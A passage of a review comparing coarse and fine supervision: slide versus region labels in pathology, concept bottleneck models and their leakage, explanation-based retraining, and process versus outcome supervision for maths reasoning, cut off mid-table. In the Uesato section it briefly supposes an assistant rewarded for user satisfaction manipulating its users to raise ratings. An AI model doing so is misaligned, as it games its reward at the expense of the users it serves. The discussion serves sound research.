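Ahmed, Rasineni and colleagues (2026), in *PC-MIL*, came closer to a fair comparison by keeping the slides the same and changing the labels. They used 1,476 prostate slides from public collections and one frozen foundation model. In some versions, every training slide had one label for the whole slide. In others, 10% to 40% of the slides instead had labels on square regions 1 to 4 mm across. The table shows three versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cancerous samples and its accuracy on healthy ones. The last column shows how many healthy regions a model cleared when its cut-off was low enough to catch 98% of the cancerous ones.

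| Training labels | Balanced accuracy, whole slides | Balanced accuracy, 1 mm regions | Healthy 1 mm regions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide labels only | 99.46% | 63.09% | 89.42% |
| 10% of slides with 4 mm regions | 99.46% | 87.14% | 77.74% |
| 40% of slides with 4, 2 and 1 mm regions | 97.31% | 97.26% | 98.18% |

Region labels did not improve the verdict on the whole slide, though at 99.46% there was hardly any room for improvement. Similarly, the end-to-end network tied with the two-stage system on eye scans.

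The model trained only on slide labels ranked small regions quite well, and its main problem was applying the wrong cut-off to them. With an adjusted cut-off, it cleared more healthy 1 mm regions than the model with 10% region labels, as the last column shows. This complicates Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that slide labels alone don't teach a model where the cancer is, even though the gain in accuracy for small regions looks large. Finding the right cut-off would take a few labelled regions, but probably not enough to retrain on. Labels on the smallest regions did improve the ranking itself, as the bottom row shows.

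Labeling the same number of slides can take different amounts of work, depending on the kind of label. A slide with region labels can supply dozens of training examples, each of which depends on a pathologist's marks. Ahmed and colleagues used existing marks from the public collections and did not compare the hours of work each kind of label required.

*Attention-based multiple instance learning for predominant growth pattern prediction in lung adenocarcinoma* (Perez-Herrera, Garcia-Gonzalez and Lopez-Linares, 2026) compares ways of training models to identify a lung tumour's main growth pattern, which affects the patient's outlook. Agreement with pathologists was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Models that learned from labelled patches and then took a majority vote across the slide reached 0.539 at best, while models that learned only from slide labels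 reached 0.578. The best result, 0.699, came from fine-tuning a foundation model on patches and then training on slide labels, but the same method lowered another foundation model's score from 0.557 to 0.243. The ranking is tentative because there were only 143 slides and the models with slide labels had the advantage of training on slides from the same hospital as the test slides.

### When the diagnosis names the wrong lesion

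Cancer detection suits multiple-instance learning because one cancerous tile makes the whole slide cancerous. The method has more trouble when a slide contains several lesions but its label names only one. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, studied 547 breast slides labeled only with the most severe lesion present. Atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), one of the milder lesions, is an abnormal growth that is not yet cancer but often leads to surgery. Only 39% of the slides on which experts had marked ADH were labeled ADH. The rest were labeled with another lesion, which trained the model to associate ADH tissue with a different diagnosis.

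The slide models separated malignant slides from the others well, with AUCs of 0.94–0.95, but they classified only 22% of ADH slides correctly. To find out why, the team gave the same models just the patches inside the marked lesion. That helped them tell benign tissue from atypical but did little for finer distinctions. Separate classifiers trained on lesion labels, one for each pair of neighbouring diagnoses, raised AUC by a further 0.06 to 0.29. Finding the lesion accounted for only about a quarter of the total gain, and naming it correctly accounted for the rest.

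Better labels alone were not enough. A single classifier that learned all seven categories from the same lesion labels improved only one of the distinctions. The disease is part of the difficulty, since ADH and low-grade cancer in the milk ducts have the same cells and differ mainly in extent. Even pathologists match an expert reference diagnosis of atypia only about half the time.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested their models at a hospital in Granada. In the original collection, the models had correctly cleared about half of the benign slides at a cut-off that caught at least 94% of the slides that were atypical or worse. In Granada they cleared between 0% and 7% of the benign slides. The foundation models' features differed so much between the two sites that a simple classifier could use them to identify which hospital a patch of fat came from. Choosing a new cut-off on 100 local slides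 did not restore the original performance. The eye team could repair its system by retraining the network that read the scan, but these classifiers have no intermediate tissue map that means the same thing in both hospitals.

### Whether the heat maps mark the lesion

CLAM and its successors usually draw their maps from the attention weights. An attention weight measures how much a tile contributes to the slide's summary, whereas the 2019 maps showed estimates of whether each tile contains cancer.

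Some attention maps look convincing, and others do not. In *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), the area highlighted on a slide of lung cancer largely overlaps the pathologist's outline. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) has a prostate slide on which two established methods gave high attention to healthy tissue. A map can also exaggerate tiny differences in attention if its colours are stretched to fill the range. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025), a standard model's attention is often close to uniform when its map uses the same colour scale as another model's.

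Single slides are easy to cherry-pick, so the measurements by Hernandez and colleagues are stronger evidence. A random patch from the lesion got more attention than a random patch from elsewhere on the slide about 80% of the time. But on 60–73% of the atypical slides, none of the 16 patches with the most attention lay inside the marked lesion, which typically covered 0.17% of the slide. The lesion also ranked just as high in attention when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right, so a pathologist can't take a sensible-looking attention map as a sign that the diagnosis is correct. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that a patch with low attention can still contribute a good deal to the prediction.

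A map that is wrong in places may still take little work to correct. *Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols* (2026) describes a method that starts from a map made without expert labels, then uses one annotation for each type of tissue on the slide. It spreads each annotation to patches that look similar or lie nearby. That first round raised balanced accuracy by 29.0%, and further annotations brought the gain to 43.5%. The method takes about 38 seconds to process a slide of 100,000 patches.

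## Concepts and explanations that people can correct

Concept bottleneck models have two stages, like the Moorfields eye system, but the first stage outputs a set of named properties, such as "bone spur" or "striped wing", instead of a tissue map. Correcting these properties can change the verdict, unlike correcting a heat map of a cancer slide.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and wrote it as

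prediction = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g turns it into a list of concept scores, and f turns those scores into a verdict. Everything f receives has to pass through the concepts. Training needs images with labels for both the concepts and the verdict, but the finished model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train it:

- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concept labels from images, while f separately learns to predict the verdict from the true concept labels. Once the model is in use, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions for the first time.
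- **Sequential.** g learns first. f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising (verdict loss) + λ × (sum of the concept losses). A large λ keeps the scores close to the concept labels. A small λ lets training bend the scores towards whatever helps the verdict.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee x-ray from 0 to 3 using the rule grade = 0.3 + 0.6 × spur + 0.6 × narrowing. It mistakes an artefact for a bone spur and scores the spur at 2. It scores the narrowing of the joint at 1, so the grade is 2.1. A radiologist sees that there is no spur and changes that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.9. Such a correction is called an intervention. The numbers here are invented, and Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as f for x-rays instead of a sum, but a correction passes through it in the same way.

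### Accuracy with and without the concepts

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. Each x-ray had a grade from 0 to 3 and labels for ten concepts that radiologists use to decide the grade. The birds belonged to 200 species, and their labels covered 112 attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the x-ray error is the root mean square error on the grade, and the bird error is the share of photographs the model misclassified.

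| Model | X-ray grading error | Bird identification error |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| End-to-end, with concepts as an extra training task | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The joint model, which trains f and g together, was about 5% better than the end-to-end model on x-rays but misclassified 2.4 more birds per hundred. With joint training, the bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all, on either task.

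The model in the last row also learned from the concept labels, but its verdict didn't have to pass through the concepts. It had the lowest error on birds and got most of the bottleneck's advantage on x-rays. So concept labels can improve a model as feedback even when the model isn't built to base its verdict on the concepts. The bottleneck's distinctive benefit is that changing a concept changes the verdict, which doesn't happen in the model with the extra task.

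Concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed. The sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the x-rays as the end-to-end model did with all of them. However, each x-ray needed eleven labels instead of one, so the quarter contained 2.75 times as many labels as the full set of grades. Koh and colleagues point out that this is worthwhile when images are scarce and a doctor is already looking at each one. There was no comparable reduction for the bird images, where the joint model did only slightly better than the end-to-end model when data were scarce.

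### Correcting concepts while the model is in use

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels from the dataset. Replacing just two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes.

Both results are somewhat optimistic. The simulated bird expert never made a mistake, and the labels assumed that all birds of a species look alike. On the x-rays, radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee. The team entered zeros for everyone else, so a zero could reflect the grade as well as the absence of a spur.

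The training method affected how well corrections worked. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its f had learned from true concepts. One joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its scores had drifted so far from their labels that f couldn't use the true values.

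Accuracy alone did not predict how much corrections would help. Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicts the output from the concepts with a simple weighted sum. Accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections then helped less, and they could not explain why. A developer who wants a correctable model therefore has to test how well corrections work.

### From one corrected case to the next

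Removing the false spur doesn't change g's weights. If the same artefact appears in tomorrow's x-ray, g will make the same mistake and the radiologist or someone else will have to correct it again. Koh and colleagues listed learning from interventions as an open question.

A correction should be good material for retraining, since it names the faulty part and gives the right value. But Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, noted that developers usually applied a correction once and then discarded it. Their concept bottleneck memory model stores each correction with g's internal description of the image, a list of numbers computed just before the concept scores. For each new image, the system finds the most similar stored mistake and reuses its correction if the distance between the two lists is below a threshold. The team chose the highest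 threshold that did not make the verdicts less accurate overall.

They filled the memory with simulated corrections and compared it with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. In the digit tasks, the model classified handwritten digits as odd or even.

| Share of verdicts correct | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered test images | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
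| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory outperformed the original model every time but did worse than fine-tuning on two of the three tasks. On the bird images selected for correction, it raised accuracy from 5.0% to 88.7%. Comparing this gain with the overall gain on bird images suggests that the memory was used on only about one in twenty of them, although the original model got more than a third wrong. Stored corrections apply only to images that resemble an old mistake, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can affect every image.

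A memory is easier to inspect and undo than a change to the weights, because a developer can delete a bad entry. It also suits the bird data unusually well, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a correction copied from one bird fits any other of that species exactly. A correction copied from one knee is less likely to fit another exactly, because their combinations of spurs and narrowing can differ.

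In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that a standard model needed about 13 corrections per bird photograph to go from roughly 68% accuracy to 90%. They attribute this to the model handling each concept separately. If someone tells it that the wing is white, its score for a white belly stays the same, although the two often occur together.

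Realignment adds a small network that learns from the existing concept labels which concepts go together. After each correction, the network updates the remaining scores without changing the values the person set. It also helps choose the next concept to check, usually the one whose score is closest to 0.5. In some tests, this reduced the number of corrections needed for a given accuracy by over 70%. Realignment makes each correction to an image more useful, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next image.

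### When corrections help

Much of this evidence comes from the same bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 72 papers on concept models that used these photographs, out of 123 examined. No one knows exactly which attributes are needed to tell the species apart, so a failure could come from the model or from the labels. The team therefore built a test in which a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, according to a rule about their body parts that is known to the team but hidden from the model.

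An end-to-end network scored 88%. A standard concept model trained on exactly the concepts in the rule scored 84.5% without corrections and 91.8% after at most one perfect correction per robot. Correcting every concept raised its score only to 92.0%. So a few corrections can be enough for a concept model to outperform an end-to-end one.

The result changed when the team used concepts that annotators might have listed after seeing only some of the robots. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but this list had six foot shapes instead, and four other shapes appeared only in the test. Even with every concept corrected perfectly, the model was 85.7% accurate, about two points below the end-to-end network. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, the correct value of every foot concept is "absent", which doesn't show whether the foot is pointy. This is the missing feature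 problem that Meek described, and only changing the list can fix it.

Human error also limits how much corrections help. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Using the true concepts, one correction from this expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but letting the expert change every uncertain concept raised it only to 86.0%. A language model acting as the corrector was right about as often overall, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the simulated expert's 42%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

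Concepts can also help without any corrections, by showing when to trust a verdict. In a second test, models checked pictures of completed Sudoku boards and could leave uncertain boards to a person, but had to be 99% accurate on the boards they judged. An end-to-end network could judge only 2.6% of the boards at that accuracy, while a standard concept model with a separate concept for each row, column and block could judge 79.8%. However, the concept model also had 27 extra labels for each board, and the end-to-end network might have done much better with more than the 1,000 boards in the set. On pictures that were harder to read, the concept model's share fell to 58.8%, because misreading one row is enough to make it reject a valid board.

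Studies with real users are rarer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two, with 705 participants in total. In the first, participants decided whether emails were fraudulent, and the model was right about eight of the ten emails each person saw. People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's verdict were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. The three groups with AI help did not differ significantly from one another.

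The concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. The second study asked participants to distinguish two species of sparrow, using concepts such as a striped chest, which is much easier to identify than "time pressure" in an email. From the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve on a verdict alone when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls.

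### Leakage: when a score carries more than its name

All of this assumes that the "bone spur" score contains only information about bone spurs. Suppose the model gives one knee a spur score of 0.62 and another 0.68. A radiologist would read both as "probably a spur". But if g has learned during joint training to output a slightly higher score when the knee is badly worn, f can use the difference to choose the grade. Replacing either score with 1 to confirm the spur also erases the information about wear.

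Researchers call this leakage. In the terms of information theory, a concept leaks information about the verdict when

I(score; verdict) > I(true concept; verdict)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity provides about the other. One concept's score can also leak information about another concept.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's accuracy may depend little on what its concepts mean. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to predict whether each remaining digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the true concept labels could do no better than guessing, or 50% accuracy. The model reached 69%. It had learned the concepts first, without any information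 about the odd-or-even task, so joint training can't explain the result. The model's score for "is a 4" reflects how much a digit looks like a 4, which provides some information about which digit it is.

A second experiment used three independent yes-or-no concepts and a verdict that was positive when at least two were true. The team left the third concept out of the bottleneck. Because the verdict depends on the third concept only when the first two disagree, the best possible AUC from the true values of the first two is 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its scores for the first two concepts also carried information about the third.

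*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a large enough concept layer can support accurate verdicts even if its weights are random. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest.

Leakage can make a model less accurate when someone correctly fixes its concepts. Concept labels are expensive, so developers often have an AI model supply them. When Skirzyński and colleagues did this in the robot test, their standard concept model started at 71.9% accuracy. Perfectly correcting every concept reduced that to 53.6%, little better than guessing. To find out why, they rounded each of the model's original concept scores to 0 or 1, so that 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. This kept the model's answer for every concept, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount because the model had been relying on the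 exact scores. The team saw the same loss on two real datasets. The rounding test takes little work, and a developer could run it on any concept model before asking experts to correct it.

### Removing the leak or making it harmless

One response is to prevent this leakage during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training requires a score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty to the loss that discourages each part of the bottleneck from holding anything beyond its own concept.

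Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use words as the bottleneck. A frozen model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the class names, and a text classifier gives a verdict from the captions alone. They call this leakage-free by construction because the classifier never receives the image and can't influence the captions. This does remove the extra information that can hide in the decimals of concept scores. But a classifier could still use incidental patterns in the captions, such as the words the captioning model tends to use for certain scenes. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry more information about the images than one might expect.

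Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues instead that leakage, where information bypasses the named concepts, is harmless if those concepts keep their own effect on the verdict. People rarely list every concept that a task needs, and a model with an incomplete list needs some leakage to be accurate.

His method adds a loss term that penalises the model if its verdict is wrong when every concept is set to its true value and the extra information is left in place. This teaches f to respond to a corrected concept and to use the extra information only for what the concepts don't cover. He tested it on the birds with just 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed numbers. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. It predicted the concepts almost as well and improved more with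 corrections.

He also compared which inputs mattered most to each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their top five inputs for a species, about as many as two training runs of the model without extra numbers. Without the new term, they shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models almost completely stop responding to corrections without this training. He also accepts as legitimate the concern that leakage can let a model rely on false cues.

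The robot test partly supports his argument. With the incomplete foot concepts, the standard concept model scored 77.6%, while a model that passes extra information alongside each concept scored 85.8% before any corrections. Perfect corrections raised the second model's score to about 88%, which only matched the end-to-end network. The model contained the information about unfamiliar feet, but f had never learned to use it.

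In retraining, a strict bottleneck lets people trace a mistake to a wrong concept, a missing concept or the rule that combines them, but the model is somewhat less accurate. A leaky model is more accurate, but if an error comes from the 500 unnamed numbers, a radiologist can check every concept without finding it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If the exact scores predict the verdict much better than the true concepts do, the list of concepts is probably missing something, and experts can try to add it.

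### Correcting the explanation of an end-to-end model

Concept models need a list of concepts, and labels for them, before training begins. The alternative, called explanatory interactive learning, is to train an end-to-end model on verdicts, work out afterwards what it relied on, and retrain it if it relied on the wrong things. Unlike an intervention on a concept, this correction changes the model's weights. But the person is correcting an explanation extracted from the trained model, and that explanation may be inaccurate.

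Koh and colleagues tested one such extraction method by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the concepts from the inner layers of an end-to-end model. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show that the model's verdict depended on the concept.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the image itself as the language of explanation. They measured how much the model's output would change with a small change to each pixel, a quantity called the input gradient. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and training then minimises

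usual loss + λ × Σ (input gradient at each marked pixel)²

If the gradient at a marked pixel is 3, that pixel adds 9λ to the loss, and lowering the gradient to 1 reduces this to λ. The usual loss still rewards correct verdicts, so the model has to learn another way to reach them.

They tried this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network learned to use the square and did badly in the test. A network penalised for using the corners learned the shapes of the digits instead. When nobody has marked anything, the team suggested training a series of models, each penalised for using the pixels that earlier ones relied on. An expert can then choose the model whose reasons look most sensible.

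CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, turns the same kind of correction into ordinary training data:

1. The system picks an unlabelled example that it would find useful to learn from.
2. It shows a person its verdict and the parts of the example that seem to have led to it.
3. The person corrects the verdict if it is wrong. If the verdict is right but rests on an irrelevant part, the person marks that part.
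4. The system makes several copies of the example with the marked part changed and the label kept the same.
5. It retrains on the enlarged set.

If a model recognises a wolf by the snow behind it, the copies show the same wolf against other backgrounds. Like the wedge-topped arch in Winston's lessons, each copy changes one thing and keeps the label. The method works with any type of model, because it changes only the data. But it needs a convincing way to alter the marked part, which is easier for a corner of an image than for a subtle difference in lighting.

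Both methods address models that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a real scientific problem, recognising disease in sugar beet leaves. The explanations showed that a network was partly relying on areas outside the leaf tissue, where no sign of the disease could be. Plant scientists marked those areas as irrelevant, and a penalty like the one Ross and colleagues used made the network rely more on the leaf.

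A high test score could not have exposed this shortcut if the test images came from the same laboratory and had the same backgrounds. A successful repair can even lower the score, because the model loses a clue that worked on those images. The model's explanations after retraining aren't sufficient evidence that the repair worked either, because penalising a pattern in them tends to remove the pattern whether or not the model has stopped using the clue. The best check is to test the model on leaves photographed against different backgrounds.

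### False cues that nobody has noticed

In the digit and leaf experiments, people could recognise the false cue once they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case where someone doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models to depend on false cues, then checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal those cues. The explanations were unreliable, especially for cues without a clear outline, such as a blurred background. Some also suggested that a model was using a false cue when it wasn't.

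A mark on such an explanation could therefore teach the model to ignore something harmless and leave the real fault in place. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had earlier replaced image models' learned weights with random ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some types of explanation map hardly changed, so they can't have depended much on what the models had learned.

This weakness also affects part of the case against concept models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) used extracted explanations to argue that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Mahinpei's and Skirzyński's teams provided stronger evidence of leakage, because they changed the inputs to f or the available concepts and measured the effect on the verdicts. Cagliyan and colleagues take the same approach with their caption model. They use gradients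 only to suggest which phrases might matter, then delete each phrase and measure how far the score for the correct class falls.

A concept bottleneck can offer some protection against a false cue even if nobody has identified it. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same type of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint concept model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it. The protection is partial, and it depends on choosing concepts that don't have the same false cue.

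A person can also be wrong about which cues are false. In the robot test, having knees affected a robot's type, but the model could detect knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who saw robots of both types with knees and decided that knees should not count. When they imposed that rule, the model became more accurate before any corrections, because it stopped using its unreliable score for knees. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the model without the rule, which finished significantly more accurate.

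## Mathematical reasoning: marking each step or only the answer

A language model solving a maths problem writes out intermediate steps that people can mark without preparing a list in advance, whereas a concept model requires them to list the concepts first. Most maths problems also have a single answer that a program can check very easily. Researchers can therefore compare single verdicts with marks on individual parts more directly than they can in medical imaging.

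Outcome supervision trains a model on whether the final answer was right, and process supervision trains it on whether each step was right. Suppose Maya buys four pens at £3 each and a notebook for £5, and pays with a £20 note. She should get £3 in change. Here are two flawed attempts at the problem.

| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pens | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 13 |
| Total cost | 12 + 5 = 18 | 13 + 5 = 17 |
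| Change | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 − 17 = 3 |
| Outcome label | Wrong | Right |
| First wrong step | Total cost | Cost of pens |

Outcome supervision penalises all of attempt A, including the correct multiplication. Process supervision marks the multiplication as correct and the addition as wrong. The last line of A subtracts correctly, but from a wrong total. Researchers usually either count everything after the first mistake as wrong or leave it unmarked.

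Attempt B reaches the correct answer because its two errors cancel out. Outcome supervision therefore rewards every line of it, including 4 × 3 = 13.

### Similar answers but different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison at DeepMind using GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. One model learned to imitate complete written solutions. Another started from five worked examples in its prompt, generated its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. Imitation used hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while the second method used only the final answer, which was one to four tokens long.

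The team measured how often each model's final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 solutions from each model that reached the correct answer, to see how many contained a wrong step.

Each model made 96 attempts at every problem. The team chose among the attempts either by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score another model's outputs. The reward model in this table learned only from final answers.

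| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on each step, but many more errors in the reasoning. In one example, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly calculated six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer of 12.

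The reasoning error rates are imprecise because the checkers often disagreed. With majority voting, the rate for the model trained on written solutions is 4.8% if both checkers had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough. For the model trained on final answers, the rates are 7.9% and 31.7%.

More surprisingly, the reward model's scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, although it had learned only whether solutions ended in the right answer. The scores agreed with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the second model on the reward model's scores instead of directly on final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Final-answer verdicts alone had therefore provided much of the benefit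 of step labels.

A reward model trained on human step labels was only slightly better at choosing among the imitation-trained model's solutions than one trained only on final answers. Of the solutions it chose, 14.1% had wrong answers instead of 14.8%, and 3.5% had reasoning errors instead of 4.4%. But only 1,560 solutions had step labels, so this was a weak test of how much many more labels would help.

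Sounder reasoning also made it easier to identify which problems a model should skip. When the imitation-trained model could skip the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only threefold for the model trained on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues warned that outcome supervision may look better in maths than it would elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result. For instance, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might get higher ratings by manipulating its users.

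### Human labels for 800,000 steps

The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested process supervision with far more labels and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used competition problems from the MATH dataset and models based on GPT-4. Labellers marked the steps of each solution in order as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. They were given the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

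The team mostly showed people solutions that had the wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, since the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a later simulation, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. The method resembles uncertainty sampling, except that it selects confident mistakes.

The step-level reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution. If three steps get 0.99, 0.20 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.18, and the 0.20 shows that the second step is the most likely to be wrong.

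For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The step-level reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts at each, the step-level reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

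OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced these results, described a model trained by rewarding each correct step. But in the experiments, the step labels trained only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions. The 78.2% therefore shows that step labels improve the selection of solutions. Their effect on a model's own reasoning had yet to be tested.

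The large-scale comparison also has a flaw, which Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model had more than ten times as many. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed.

### The same solutions with three kinds of label

A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Human labels for all of them would have cost too much, so the large step-level reward model stood in for the people. The team trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

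- **Step labels.** The large reward model marked each step up to the first mistake.
- **Verdicts from the large reward model.** It labelled the whole solution right only if it judged every step to be right.
- **Verdicts from the answer key.** A program labelled the solution right if the final answer matched.

Each small reward model then picked one of 500 solutions to each test problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, and verdicts from the answer key gave the worst.

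The answer key did worst because some of its labels were misleading. It would label attempt B right, which would train a reward model to accept 4 × 3 = 13. The large reward model would label the same attempt wrong if it detected the error. Both labels are single verdicts, so the gap in their results reflects the quality of the verdicts, not their lack of detail.

The gap between the large reward model's verdicts and its step labels shows the value of locating the mistake. The same model judged the same solutions by the same standard, but only the step labels showed where the first mistake was. The Moorfields experiment had no control of this kind. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gain to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking another one wrong adds little information, while the position of the error varies between solutions.

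Which comparison matters more depends on the task. Lightman and colleagues preferred the large reward model's verdicts as the baseline because they thought correct answers reached by wrong reasoning were unusually common in MATH. The gap is larger for a developer who has only an answer key, but that developer can label solutions with almost no effort.

The two kinds of label can also take different amounts of work for the same number of solutions. Without an answer key, a person has to look for a mistake before judging a solution, so reporting where it is takes little extra work. A program with an answer key can give millions of verdicts in the time a person needs to read a few solutions. The experiment stopped at 200 solutions per problem and did not set a budget for each kind of label.

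Lightman and colleagues think the difference in scale explains why Uesato's team found so little difference in final answers. Their own results suggest that a few step labels lead to about the same accuracy as many verdicts, and that adding more step labels leads to higher accuracy than verdicts do.

Both studies are out of date as measures of what models can do, but their comparisons of labels remain useful. In tests from September 2026, a majority vote over eight attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 80.1% on MATH. The OpenAI team had needed the best of 1,860 attempts by a GPT-4 model to reach 78.2% on its 500 MATH problems.

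### Making step labels from the answer key

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to derive them from final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish a solution several times from each step and checked whether each attempt reached the correct answer. VinePPO uses the same idea, but *Math-Shepherd* turns the results into training labels for a reward model.

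Suppose a model writes eight continuations from Maya's correct first step, 4 × 3 = 12, and six of them reach the correct answer, £3. The soft label for that step is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. If all eight continuations from 12 + 5 = 18 reach the wrong answer, that step gets 0 under both methods.

With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched human judgement on 86% of 160 steps. More continuations made the labels less accurate, because each extra one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

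The Math-Shepherd team used the labels to train solvers as well as reward models, while Lightman's team had used theirs only for reward models. In reinforcement learning, the Math-Shepherd team rewarded the solver after every step and compared this with a single reward from an outcome model at the end. They measured accuracy on one answer to each problem.

| Solver and test | Before | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
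|---|---|---|---|
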